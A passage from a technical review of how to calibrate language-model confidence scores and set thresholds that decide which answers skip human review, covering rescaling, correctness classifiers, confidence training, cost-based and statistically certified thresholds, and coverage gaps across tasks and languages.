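In the earlier example, if the list contains only the two tasks and the two languages, every group already looks calibrated at 0.9, so the algorithm stops at once and corrects nothing.

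Adding Norwegian invoices to the list is enough to correct all four combinations. The algorithm first lowers the confidence of Norwegian invoice answers to 0.82, because they are right 82% of the time. The only invoice answers left at 0.9 are then the English ones, which are right 98% of the time, so it raises them to 0.98. The only Norwegian answers left at 0.9 are quiz answers, which it also raises to 0.98. That leaves the English quiz answers, which it lowers to 0.82.

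The procedure must end because every step lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. Shifting the confidence by $d$ on a share $s$ of the answers lowers the score by $s d^2$. Each of the four steps here lowers it by 0.25 × 0.08² = 0.0016, taking it from 0.09 to 0.0836 in total.

The groups can be based on any information the software has about a request, such as its task, language, length or customer. A builder without a reliable list of tasks can cluster requests by meaning, or have a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each request, such as whether it involves arithmetic. Dividing a task into groups can also improve how its answers are ranked by confidence, which Platt scaling can't do.

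Each step of the method reuses labels that earlier steps have already fitted, so a long run starts to fit noise. The builder therefore needs a separate labelled sample to decide when to stop. The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. A new task receives whatever corrections apply to its language, length and customer, and these may be wrong for that task.

### Classifiers trained to predict correctness

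A classifier can use information beyond the raw confidence. Alves and Vermeersch compare this approach with simpler ones in the most detail. Their small language model answered questions from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, and from TruthfulQA, where the model chooses an option without a passage to use. A program graded the answers against reference answers, and 81% of the test answers were right.

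Alves and Vermeersch compared eight confidence scores on these answers. One came from their hidden-state classifier, and three came from classifiers that use only text. The text classifiers turn the context, question and answer into lists of numbers and pass them to a logistic regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or XGBoost (a sequence of trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones).

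| Score | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Resolution | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy | AUROC on six other datasets | Coverage at 95% accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 0.82 | 20.7% |
| Text, random forest | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Text, XGBoost | 0.27 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 17.8% | 0.73 | 0.4% |
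| Text, logistic regression | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.80 | 9.0% | 0.73 | 0.4% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.73 | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.68 | 0.0% |
| Separate judging call | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.0% |
| Score written with the answer | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.60 | 0.0% |

Before rescaling, the three scores with the lowest ECE were also the three that would have let almost no answers skip human review at 95% accuracy. Platt scaling brought every score's ECE to 0.02 or less but didn't change which answers a confidence threshold can separate. The remaining difference between the scores is their resolution, or how well they distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the hidden-state classifier has the highest.

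The hidden-state classifier's high initial ECE came partly from how its training examples were weighted. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, so Alves and Vermeersch balanced the two groups by giving each right answer a third of the weight of a wrong one. As a result, an answer with a true 75% chance of being right gets a score of about 0.5. Platt scaling can correct this almost completely by adding about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, to the log-odds. Differences in grading also contributed, because the test questions had several accepted answers and the training questions had only one.

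The drop in ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 shows how well Platt scaling works on more answers of the same kind. Alves and Vermeersch divided the test answers, 98.5% of which came from SQuAD, into ten parts. They fitted the correction on nine parts and applied it to the tenth, repeating this for each part. They report no ECE for any dataset outside the training data, so the result is not evidence that the correction transfers.

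The classifier did poorly on TruthfulQA, even though its training data included some of that dataset's questions. The model answered about half of the 164 TruthfulQA test questions correctly, and the classifier's AUROC on them was only 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70). The judging call's AUROC was 0.66, but the sample is too small to tell which was better. The pooled AUROC of 0.88 is therefore almost no evidence of how well the classifier works on questions without a passage.

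The six other datasets do come with passages. Alves and Vermeersch applied the classifier to them without refitting it and kept the threshold at 0.5. The coverage figures below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 0.5 | Selective error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and TruthfulQA test questions | 81% | 0.88 | 65% | 5% |
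| RelationExtraction (single facts) | 82% | 0.90 | 82% | 6% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 73% | 0.78 | 64% | 15% |
| TextbookQA (school science) | 62% | 0.82 | 15% | 11% |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 60% | 0.82 | 35% | 14% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 50% | 0.76 | 32% | 25% |
| RACE (English exams) | 50% | 0.82 | about 30% | about 20% |

The ranking transferred much better than the threshold. AUROC stayed at 0.76 or higher on every dataset, but the error rate among accepted answers ranged from 6% to 25%. AUROC was the same on TextbookQA, DuoRC and RACE, but the gate accepted about twice as many answers on DuoRC and RACE as on TextbookQA.

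Across all six datasets, selective error rose from 5% to 12%, mostly because the language model was less accurate. If the classifier had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, the drop in accuracy from 81% to 65% would by itself have raised selective error to about 11%. A builder with only a rough estimate of accuracy on a new task can use the same calculation to predict much of the change in selective error. But the builder could not have used it to predict the low coverage on TextbookQA, where the classifier gave low scores to most right answers too.

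Choosing a new threshold on the new datasets restored 95% accuracy, but coverage fell to 20.7%, about a third of the original figure. Coverage with the other seven scores was at most 0.4%. These results come from one small model, and both authors work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study.

A larger model's stated confidence may be more informative than gemma-2-2b-it's. Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal states. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence corrected with isotonic regression had a lower error than the classifier on six of the seven datasets and tied on the other. For the other two models, the classifier was usually better.

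Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, used far fewer labels on a narrower problem, which was to judge whether a language model had written the right call to an external tool, such as a search service. Their method extracts a draft of the call from each of the model's layers and measures how similar each draft is to the final version. They trained a classifier on these similarities and the model's token probability, using 1,500 calls, 30 for each of 50 tools.

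For Llama3-8B-Instruct, a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't use bins was 0.184 for the raw token probability, 0.041 after a simple correction with 25 bins, and 0.037 for the classifier with logistic regression. The simple correction achieved nearly all the improvement in calibration. The classifier helped mainly in choosing which calls to run, especially when a wrong call would have serious consequences.

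When Subramani and colleagues tested this classifier on tools absent from its training data, its error was 0.036, practically the same. For two other Llama models, the error rose slightly, from 0.050 to 0.054 and from 0.025 to 0.032. A random forest did worse on unseen tools for all three models, and its error for Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.040 to 0.065. The random forest is more flexible, so it had probably learned details of particular tools.

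### Training the model to state its confidence

The most expensive method changes the language model itself. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer each school maths problem in the GSM8K dataset ten times. They then trained each model to give its percentage of right answers as its confidence, so a model that got a problem right seven times should report 70. They did not train the models on the answers or the reasoning. Yang and colleagues measure the same percentage, but here the model writes its confidence after the answer.

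Jang and colleagues tested the models on new GSM8K questions and on two datasets not used in training, MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and ARC-Challenge (science exam questions).

| Model | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
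| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

ECE and accuracy improved in all six cases. When their confidence was low, the models also wrote longer answers and checked their work more often, without being trained to. But when Jang and colleagues trained the Llama model with randomly assigned confidence labels, its ECE on GSM8K was only about 0.05 higher than with the correct labels, and still about half the untrained model's. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning a more realistic overall level of confidence. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and on MATH-500 that rise was modest for Llama and almost zero for Qwen.

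Other papers change the training objective. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score calculated on the tokens that express confidence. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected squared error is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $c=p$. *ADVICE* (2025) attributes much of models' overconfidence to their failure to take their own answer into account when stating confidence. It trains them to take the answer into account and reports better calibration, including in settings outside the training data.

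Training a model only for accuracy can make its confidence scores unreliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* compares training on example answers with reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate but extremely overconfident. Their reasoning determines the decision before they state it, so the probability of the decision token carries no information about confidence. Training on examples gave much better calibration, even on data unlike the training data, but improved accuracy less.

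*Confidence is Not Universal*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether confidence training works across different kinds of task. It finds that training on one reasoning task often improves calibration on other reasoning tasks and keeps or improves accuracy. Training also transfers among tasks that require the model to find or copy information. However, training on one of these two groups worsens both calibration and accuracy on the other.

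The paper's explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. The model may be unsure whether its steps are right on a reasoning task, or whether it has found the right evidence on a retrieval task. When the model learned to express these two uncertainties separately, training again transferred between the families.

This fits the pattern in Alves and Vermeersch's results. Their classifier was trained almost entirely on questions with passages, and it did better on six unfamiliar datasets with passages than on TruthfulQA, which has none. The highest plausible AUROC on TruthfulQA, 0.70, is below the lowest estimate on the other six, 0.76. But TruthfulQA supplied less than 1% of the training questions, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from.

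### Why some corrections transfer and others fail

Part of the disagreement about transfer comes from what each study compares. Jang and colleagues compare a trained model with the untrained one on the new task, and by that standard the training transfers well. Compared with the old task, however, the new one shows worse calibration: the Llama model's ECE on MATH-500 is three times its ECE on GSM8K. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier also succeeds by the first standard, since it ranks answers on the six datasets better than any other score. For a gate, the important comparison is between the error rate the builder expected and the one the old threshold produces, and by that standard the classifier fails on most of the datasets.

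Transfer also depends on how similar the tasks are, but a confidence score can transfer poorly even between two tasks of the same type. Chen and colleagues trained T5, an older language model, to predict whether its own sentiment labels were right. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.89 on the Amazon reviews used in training and 0.62 on SST-5, a sentiment task that uses film reviews. In a separate experiment in the same paper, the model's ordinary probabilities had an AUROC of 0.79 on the film reviews, so the trained score was probably worse there than the ordinary probabilities. On a set of inference questions that people had written to fool language models, another trained score had an AUROC of 0.44, which is below chance.

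The failure may come from what the score depends on. When Chen and colleagues hid the predicted label from the model, its AUROC on Amazon reviews fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. When they hid the review instead, it fell to 0.70. The model had therefore mostly learned which reviews were difficult, and features that make a product review difficult need not make a film review difficult. Subramani and colleagues' classifier uses signs of how the model arrived at its output, which have less to do with the subject. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the scores based on text also lost nearly all their coverage on new datasets, while the one based on hidden states kept a third. This explanation is plausible, but the three studies differ in models, tasks and measures, so they don't prove it.

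A correction fitted on one task can make confidence less accurate on another. Suppose that when a model reports 0.9 confidence, 98% of its answers are right on task A but only 82% on task B. A correction fitted on task A changes 0.9 to 0.98, which doubles the error on task B from 0.08 to 0.16. The error on task A doubles by the same amount if the correction is fitted on task B, because 0.9 becomes 0.82.

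A builder can estimate this risk by leaving out one task at a time, fitting the correction on the others, and comparing the errors of the corrected and raw confidence on the task left out. Splitting the answers at random would hide the problem, because both halves would contain answers from every task. If the gaps vary across tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.05, as they did across Imam's 11 sources, the corrected confidence on a new task is likely to be off by up to 10 points in either direction, even if the average gap is estimated perfectly. Answers with a corrected confidence of 0.9 could then be right anywhere from 80% to nearly 100% of the time, and the builder can't narrow that range until someone labels answers from the new task.

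## Setting the threshold when there are several tasks

Even when a model's confidence is well calibrated, a builder still has to decide how confident the model must be before the software acts on an answer without human review. The builder can choose this threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the work of reviewing answers, or by setting a limit on the error rate.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

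Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, a wrong answer costs $e$ if the software acts on it, and a review costs $r$. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)e$, and sending it to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs $r$. Accepting is no more expensive than reviewing when $(1-p)e \le r$, which means

$$p \ge 1-\frac{r}{e}$$

In 1970, C. K. Chow described optimal rules for declining to answer, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020).

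Human reviewers do make mistakes. If a share $h$ of the answers they return is wrong, a review has an expected cost of $r+he$, and the rule becomes

$$p \ge 1-\frac{r}{e}-h$$

With a review at 5, an error at 50 and $h=0.04$, the threshold is 1 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.86.

In the two-task example, all 2,000 answers have a raw confidence of 0.9, so a gate at 0.86 accepts them all. 200 of them are wrong, at a cost of 10,000. Correcting confidence separately for each task changes it to 0.98 on task A and 0.82 on task B, and the same gate then sends task B's answers to reviewers.

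| | Cost on task A | Cost on task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence: accept everything | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Corrected confidence: accept A, review B | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| No gate: review everything | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 |

Reviewing task B costs 5,000 for the reviews and 2,000 for the 40 errors that remain afterwards.

Miscalibration costs money only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. The model was underconfident by 0.08 on task A, but its confidence of 0.90 and its accuracy of 0.98 are both above the threshold of 0.86, so correcting the confidence saved nothing. When an answer is on the wrong side, the expected loss is $e$ times the distance between its true probability of being correct and the threshold. For task B this is 50 × 0.04 = 2 per answer, which accounts for all of the 2,000 saved.

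The rule also limits how much a high error cost can raise the threshold. As $e$ grows, $r/e$ shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches $1-h$, which is 0.96 here. No error cost would justify sending Task A's answers to these reviewers, because the answers are right 98% of the time and review would double the number of errors from 20 to 40.

This limit depends on the assumption that reviewers are wrong equally often whatever the model answered. Suppose instead that they miss a share $m$ of the model's errors and never spoil a right answer. A review then costs $r+m(1-p)e$, and the threshold is

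$$1-\frac{r}{(1-m)e}$$

If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the threshold is 0.875, and it approaches 1 as errors become more expensive. A builder therefore needs to know how often reviewers are wrong and which answers they get wrong. Both versions assume enough reviewers to check every answer the gate sends them.

### Fitting a threshold to a target error rate

A deployer who can't estimate the cost of an error may prefer to limit selective error, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, to a target such as 5%. To fit the threshold, the builder sorts a task's labelled answers by confidence, lowers the threshold one value at a time, and keeps the lowest one that meets the target. For invoices in the sample report, selective error is 2.0% at a threshold of 0.95, 4.2% at 0.80 and 5.8% at 0.60, so the fitted threshold is 0.80. This raises coverage from 75% to 95%.

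This method doesn't need calibrated confidence, but it picks a threshold whose error rate in the sample is just within the target. The true error rate is then about as likely to be above the target as below it.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how often this happens with decision models and other classifiers on six datasets, covering content moderation, attacks on AI agents, unsafe agent behaviour and search result filtering. Their systems have no human reviewer. The software allows a message or discards a document only when the estimated risk is low enough, and otherwise blocks the message or keeps the document. The error rate among allowed messages or discarded documents corresponds to selective error.

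Across error limits from 5% to 50%, the error rate on test data exceeded the limit in 51.7% of the cases that could be scored when fitted thresholds were used. The average excess was small, at 1.2 percentage points, counting cases within the limit as zero. Imam had a worse result with Zuse, where a threshold set for 5% errors gave an error rate of 8.9% on another split of the same test suite.

Messoudi and Mansar also tried treating the raw scores as calibrated probabilities, without fitting anything. The error rate then exceeded the limit less often, in 42% of cases, but by an average of 7.1 points and in one case by 73. With a limit of 15%, the same threshold was too strict for one moderation dataset, where Jev's error rate was 3.3% and it allowed only 68.7% of the harmless messages, and too loose for a dataset of scientific papers, where its error rate was 22.8%.

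### Certifying a threshold with a statistical test

A builder who needs more assurance can require statistical evidence that the true error rate is below the limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, proposed a general method for this. The builder chooses an error limit $\alpha$, a risk $\delta$ of certifying a bad threshold, and a list of candidate thresholds. If a candidate accepts $n$ labelled answers, of which $k$ are wrong, the builder calculates

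$$P=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

This is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. A small value is evidence that the true rate is below $\alpha$.

Testing many thresholds, like testing many tasks, raises the chance that one passes by luck. The builder can again divide $\delta$ by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Another method, fixed-sequence testing, doesn't require dividing $\delta$, but the builder must fix the order of the tests before looking at the labels. The builder starts with the strictest threshold, certifies it if $P\le\delta$, moves to the next one down, and stops at the first failure. With either method, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every certified threshold has a true error rate within the limit, so the builder can use the lowest certified one.

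The table applies fitting and fixed-sequence testing to the sample report, with a limit of 5% and $\delta=0.10$.

| | Invoices | Product questions | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among answers accepted at 0.95 | 6 of 300 | 36 of 240 | 2 of 40 |
| $P$ at 0.95 | 0.007 | almost 1 | 0.68 |
| Errors among answers accepted at 0.80 | 16 of 380 | 66 of 340 | 8 of 64 |
| $P$ at 0.80 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |
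| Fitted threshold and coverage | 0.80, 95% | none | 0.95, 50% |
| Certified threshold and coverage | 0.95, 75% | none | none |

The test rejects the fitted threshold of 0.80 for invoices because 16 errors in 380 answers would be unsurprising if the true error rate were 5%. For complaints, no result could have passed, because at this limit and risk a threshold needs at least 45 accepted answers to pass, even if all of them are right, or 122 with a Bonferroni correction for 50 candidate thresholds.

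In the tests by Messoudi and Mansar, certified thresholds exceeded the limit on test data in only 7.8% of cases, by an average of 0.1 points. With a limit of 15%, certification raised the share of harmless messages that Jev allowed from 68.7% to 96.8% and lowered the error rate on scientific papers from 22.8% to 13.7%. But the method certified no threshold in 129 of 282 cases, and with a limit of 5% it certified a threshold in only 10 of 47 cases. When the method certifies no threshold, a gate has to send everything to reviewers until the builder has more labels or a better model.

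Conformal risk control is a related method with a different promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to limit the expected value of a loss that never increases as a system becomes more cautious. For a gate, the loss can be 1 if the software accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. If a threshold accepts $k$ wrong answers out of $n$ labelled requests, including those it sends to review, the builder takes the lowest threshold for which

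$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

For complaints, the threshold of 0.95 passes, because (2 + 1)/(80 + 1) is 3.7%. But the limit applies to the share of all requests that are accepted and wrong, which is coverage times selective error. At 50% coverage, a 5% limit allows up to 10% of accepted answers to be wrong. This is why Yao and colleagues chose Learn then Test for their language study.

Selective error doesn't meet the condition on the loss, because raising a threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a proof that the method can fail badly without that condition, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that don't meet it. The guarantee also holds only on average over the labelled sample and the new request, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A builder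 has only one labelled sample, and an unlucky one can produce a threshold whose error rate is too high.

Both guarantees require future requests to resemble the labelled ones. Learn then Test assumes independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled requests and the new one is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) pairs this assumption with the condition that the model stays fixed. A new model version, a reworded prompt or a change in the mix of tasks can break either assumption.

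### Why an average guarantee does not protect each task

A certificate for all traffic together can be valid even when one task has far too many errors. If task B in the two-task example makes up 15% of requests, the overall error rate at a threshold of 0.9 is 4.4%. A large enough random sample of the traffic would therefore certify that threshold for a 5% limit, even though 18% of the accepted answers on task B are wrong.

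*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) reports results for a classifier that sorts tweets into three classes. With a confidence threshold fitted on pooled data, the classifier labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets without review, although it had not been trained on either language. Only 33.8% and 37.6% of those labels, respectively, were correct, about the rate expected from guessing. Thresholds based on a few hundred examples from each language sent about 95% or more of these tweets to review.

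Separate thresholds also showed how much review each language needs. The system had to send 42.9% of Somali news articles to review to reach the target reliability of 90%. The pooled threshold sent only 9.5% of them, which was too few to reach the target.

A builder can get a guarantee for each task by running the test separately on each task's labels. To keep the chance of at least one false guarantee at 10% across 20 tasks, the builder divides $\delta$ by 20, which raises the minimum number of error-free accepted answers per task from 45 to 104. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that Yao and colleagues say would give a guarantee for each group.

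### One threshold or several

One threshold on corrected confidence corresponds to a different raw threshold for each task. With the temperatures fitted for the two-task example, a corrected threshold of 0.86 corresponds to raw thresholds of 0.73 on task A and 0.93 on task B. Correction helps in practice because a change in costs requires only a new threshold from the formula. A threshold fitted to a target error rate has to be fitted again whenever the target changes.

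If the cost of an error, the cost of a review and the accuracy of reviewers are the same on every task, using one threshold on well-calibrated confidence gives the lowest total cost. Setting a separate threshold for each task to meet the same target error rate can cost much more, because the target limits the average error among accepted answers, while minimizing cost requires deciding whether to review each answer based on its own probability of error.

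Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers on each of two tasks. On the first task, 80 answers have a confidence of 0.99 and 20 have 0.80. On the second, all 100 have 0.93. If the target error rate is 5% on each task, the gate accepts every answer on the first task, where the average error is 4.8%. It accepts none on the second, where the error would be 7%. Reviewers then check answers that are right 93% of the time, while the software acts on 20 answers that are right only 80% of the time. At the costs used above, the total is 940. A single threshold of 0.86 for both tasks sends only those 20 answers to review and reduces the total to 530.

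A target for each task still makes sense when a contract or regulation sets one, or when the deployer can't estimate how serious an error would be. It is also an option when confidence scores rank a task's answers well but the builder has too few labels across the confidence range to correct the scores reliably.

Tasks with different costs need different thresholds even if calibration is perfect. Suppose an error on task B costs 30 instead of 50, because customers notice and report it quickly. The threshold for task B falls to 1 − 5/30 − 0.04 = 0.79, so the gate should accept its answers at a corrected confidence of 0.82. Accepting one costs 5.4 on average, and reviewing it costs 6.2. Task A keeps its threshold of 0.86. A task's threshold would also be lower if its documents were long and took more time to review, or if reviewers made more mistakes on it.

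### One threshold in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues tested how a single threshold affects many groups of requests, using languages as the groups. Languages are easier to compare than tasks because the same request can appear in all of them. Two tasks contain different requests, so it is harder to tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the requests.

Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 voice-assistant requests at random from the MASSIVE test set and sent all 51 language versions of each to three decision models. The question and the 59 possible intents stayed in English, as might happen if a developer wrote them once for all users. The threshold was 0.9. Before sending the first request, they wrote down the sample, the scoring rules and the main measure.

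That measure, the handling gap, covers only requests that a model answered correctly in both English and another language. It is the share of these requests that the gate accepts in English minus the share it accepts in the other language, averaged over the 50 non-English languages.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling gap in points, with 95% interval | 11.2 (9.0 to 13.3) | 11.7 (10.2 to 13.2) | 8.6 (7.2 to 9.9) |
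| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Lowest coverage | 27%, Javanese | 33%, Tamil | 48%, Welsh |
| Highest selective error | 8.1%, Javanese | 7.0%, Albanian | 8.2%, Albanian |
| Right answers sent to review, English | 22% of requests | 16% | 13% |
| Right answers sent to review, Swahili | 32% of requests | 33% | 24% |
| Languages with detectably lower coverage than English | 45 | 44 | 47 |
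| Languages with detectably higher ECE than English | 0 | 1 | 6 |

English did better in all 150 combinations of model and language. The gap was about 2 points for languages such as Russian, but it reached 39 points for Tamil on Microsoft's model.

On gpt-6-luna, no language's ECE differed from that of English by more than 1.8 points, even though coverage was up to 32 points lower. The model got 78% of the English requests right and 66% of the Swahili ones, so if it is well calibrated, its average confidence must be lower in Swahili. If its confidence doesn't distinguish right Swahili answers from wrong ones, it will be lower for the right ones too. The lower coverage is therefore not in itself evidence of miscalibration. This is also consistent with Imam's finding that calibration varies little between European languages, since similar calibration does not imply similar coverage.

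Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if 75% of answers were right in every language, to see how much of the coverage gap came from lower accuracy. Coverage for English was still 6.9 to 9.0 points above the average for the other languages. The adjustment changes the mix of right and wrong answers but not how often the gate accepts each kind, so it can't remove the effect of lower accuracy on confidence itself.

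Yao and colleagues also gave each language its own threshold. They fitted the thresholds to a selective error of 5% on half of the requests, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The written plan did not include this analysis or the certification tests, so both are weaker evidence than the handling gap.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
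|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English at the 5% target | 57.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Average coverage in the other languages | 40.5% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| Fitted thresholds that exceeded 5% on new requests | 48.9% | 52.7% | 51.2% |
| Thresholds certified with 150 labels per language | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| Thresholds certified with 300 labels | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| Thresholds certified with 500 labels | 18% | 87% | 78% |

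English kept a lead of 17 to 19 points. A separate threshold, like rescaling, can't make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. About half of the fitted thresholds missed the target on new requests, much as in the tests by Messoudi and Mansar. Most misses were small, and the average error rate on new requests was 5.1% to 5.2%.

With $\delta=0.10$, certification first succeeded in more than half of the cases at 300 labels per language, or 15,300 labelled requests across all 51 languages, and only on two of the models. It rarely succeeded on gpt-6-luna, whose selective error in English was already 5.1% at a threshold of 0.9, which made it hard to prove that a threshold met the 5% limit. Certification also succeeded more often in English than in other languages. With 500 labels, Perplexity Decider's English threshold passed in every split, compared with only 12% of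 splits for Khmer.

The results also depended on where the fixed sequence began. Yao and colleagues started at 0.99. When they added 1.00 as the first candidate, the procedure certified no threshold for the Microsoft and Perplexity models. Neither ever returned a probability of 1.00, so the first test had no accepted answers and the procedure stopped. A builder should start the sequence at a threshold likely to accept enough answers to pass, and choose it without looking at the labels used for the test.

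MASSIVE consists of English requests and their translations, which could favor English. To check this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written, with human translations into English. Among requests answered correctly in both versions, the gate still accepted the English versions more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 points. Translating the question and the intent descriptions into the language of the request didn't close the gap. On gpt-6-luna, it widened the gap from 8.3 to 18.1 points on a set of 150 requests.

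### Equal error and equal coverage

Unequal coverage and unequal error harm people in different ways. If a gate accepts a smaller share of answers in Swahili than in other languages, Swahili speakers may wait longer for answers that were already correct. If a larger share of the accepted Swahili answers is wrong, they receive more bad decisions without review. When a model is less accurate on one group, or its confidence is less informative there, a deployer often can't equalise both coverage and error across groups.

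In the language study, for example, Perplexity Decider got 71% of Swahili requests right, and its coverage in English was 78%. To match that coverage in Swahili, the gate would have to accept 78 of every 100 requests, of which at most 71 could be right. Even if confidence separated right and wrong answers perfectly, at least 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with a selective error of 3.6% in English. The deployer could instead raise the English threshold until coverage there also fell to 48%, but this would send reviewers another 30% of the English requests without helping anyone who writes in Swahili.

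Yao and colleagues also tested a small classifier trained on MASSIVE data in every language. Its handling gap was only 1.8 points, and it accepted 91% of English requests. However, 13.9% of its accepted answers were wrong in its worst language, compared with at most 8.2% for the decision models. On XNLI, the inference task, gpt-6-luna had both lower coverage in Urdu than in English (47% compared with 68%) and higher selective error (29% compared with 11%). A deployer who had checked only the voice-assistant requests would have expected slow service for Urdu speakers, but not so many wrong answers.

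Raising the threshold for all groups can widen the gap in error rates between them. Jones and colleagues studied this on five datasets in which image and text classifiers tend to rely on misleading cues, such as negation words in MultiNLI, an English inference dataset. They grouped examples by true label and cue, then raised the threshold for all groups together. As average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

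On CelebA, a set of photographs in which the model had to judge hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. The model was wrong more than half the time on that group, and its most confident answers there were the most likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the distribution of confidence, a higher threshold improves accuracy for a group on which the model is usually right and reduces it for a group on which the model is usually wrong.

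Unlike tasks, these groups depend on the true label, so a gate can't recognise them in advance or give them their own thresholds. Earlier work had already found large differences between groups on these datasets. For both reasons, the results are only weak evidence of how often a higher threshold would harm a task in practice, but they are a good reason to recheck each task's selective error after raising a shared threshold.

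The cost rule applies one threshold on calibrated confidence to every answer. It doesn't try to equalize coverage or selective error, so both can differ between groups. If slow service to one group is a harm, the deployer can add the cost of the delay to $r$ for that group, which lowers its threshold and accepts more errors there. This makes the tradeoff between delay and errors explicit, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the delay.

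Improving the model on the weaker group can reduce both differences. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to do well on their worst group, which made accuracy more equal across groups before any gate was applied. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in every group. Yao and colleagues got a similar benefit without training by having another language model translate each request into English first. At a threshold of 0.9, the handling gap fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, and coverage in Swahili rose from 36% to 58% on gpt-6-luna and from 41% to 72% on Microsoft's model.

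Translation didn't remove the whole difference. When each language had its own threshold for a 5% error rate, English's lead in coverage fell from 18.0 to 6.7 points on Microsoft's model and from 18.9 to 10.8 on Perplexity's. On gpt-6-luna the lead was still 13.7 points, and coverage in the other languages had not risen detectably.

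## What tests of escalation have found

A confidence threshold is useful only if the answers it sends to review include more of the errors than a random sample of the same size would. A random 40% of answers, for instance, would include about 40% of the errors. In the two-task example, correcting confidence separately for each task sends all of task B to review, which is half of the answers and includes 180 of the 200 errors, or 90%.

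The classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on hidden states did almost as well. To meet their 95% accuracy target, it sent 38% of answers to review. Of those, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would have seen about 85% of the errors. A random forest that used only text had to send 77% of answers to review to meet the same target, and 24% of those were wrong, not much more than in a random sample.

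Few tests of escalation report this comparison, but it can often be calculated from their published figures. The calculations here assume that reviewers correct every error they see.

### Content moderation

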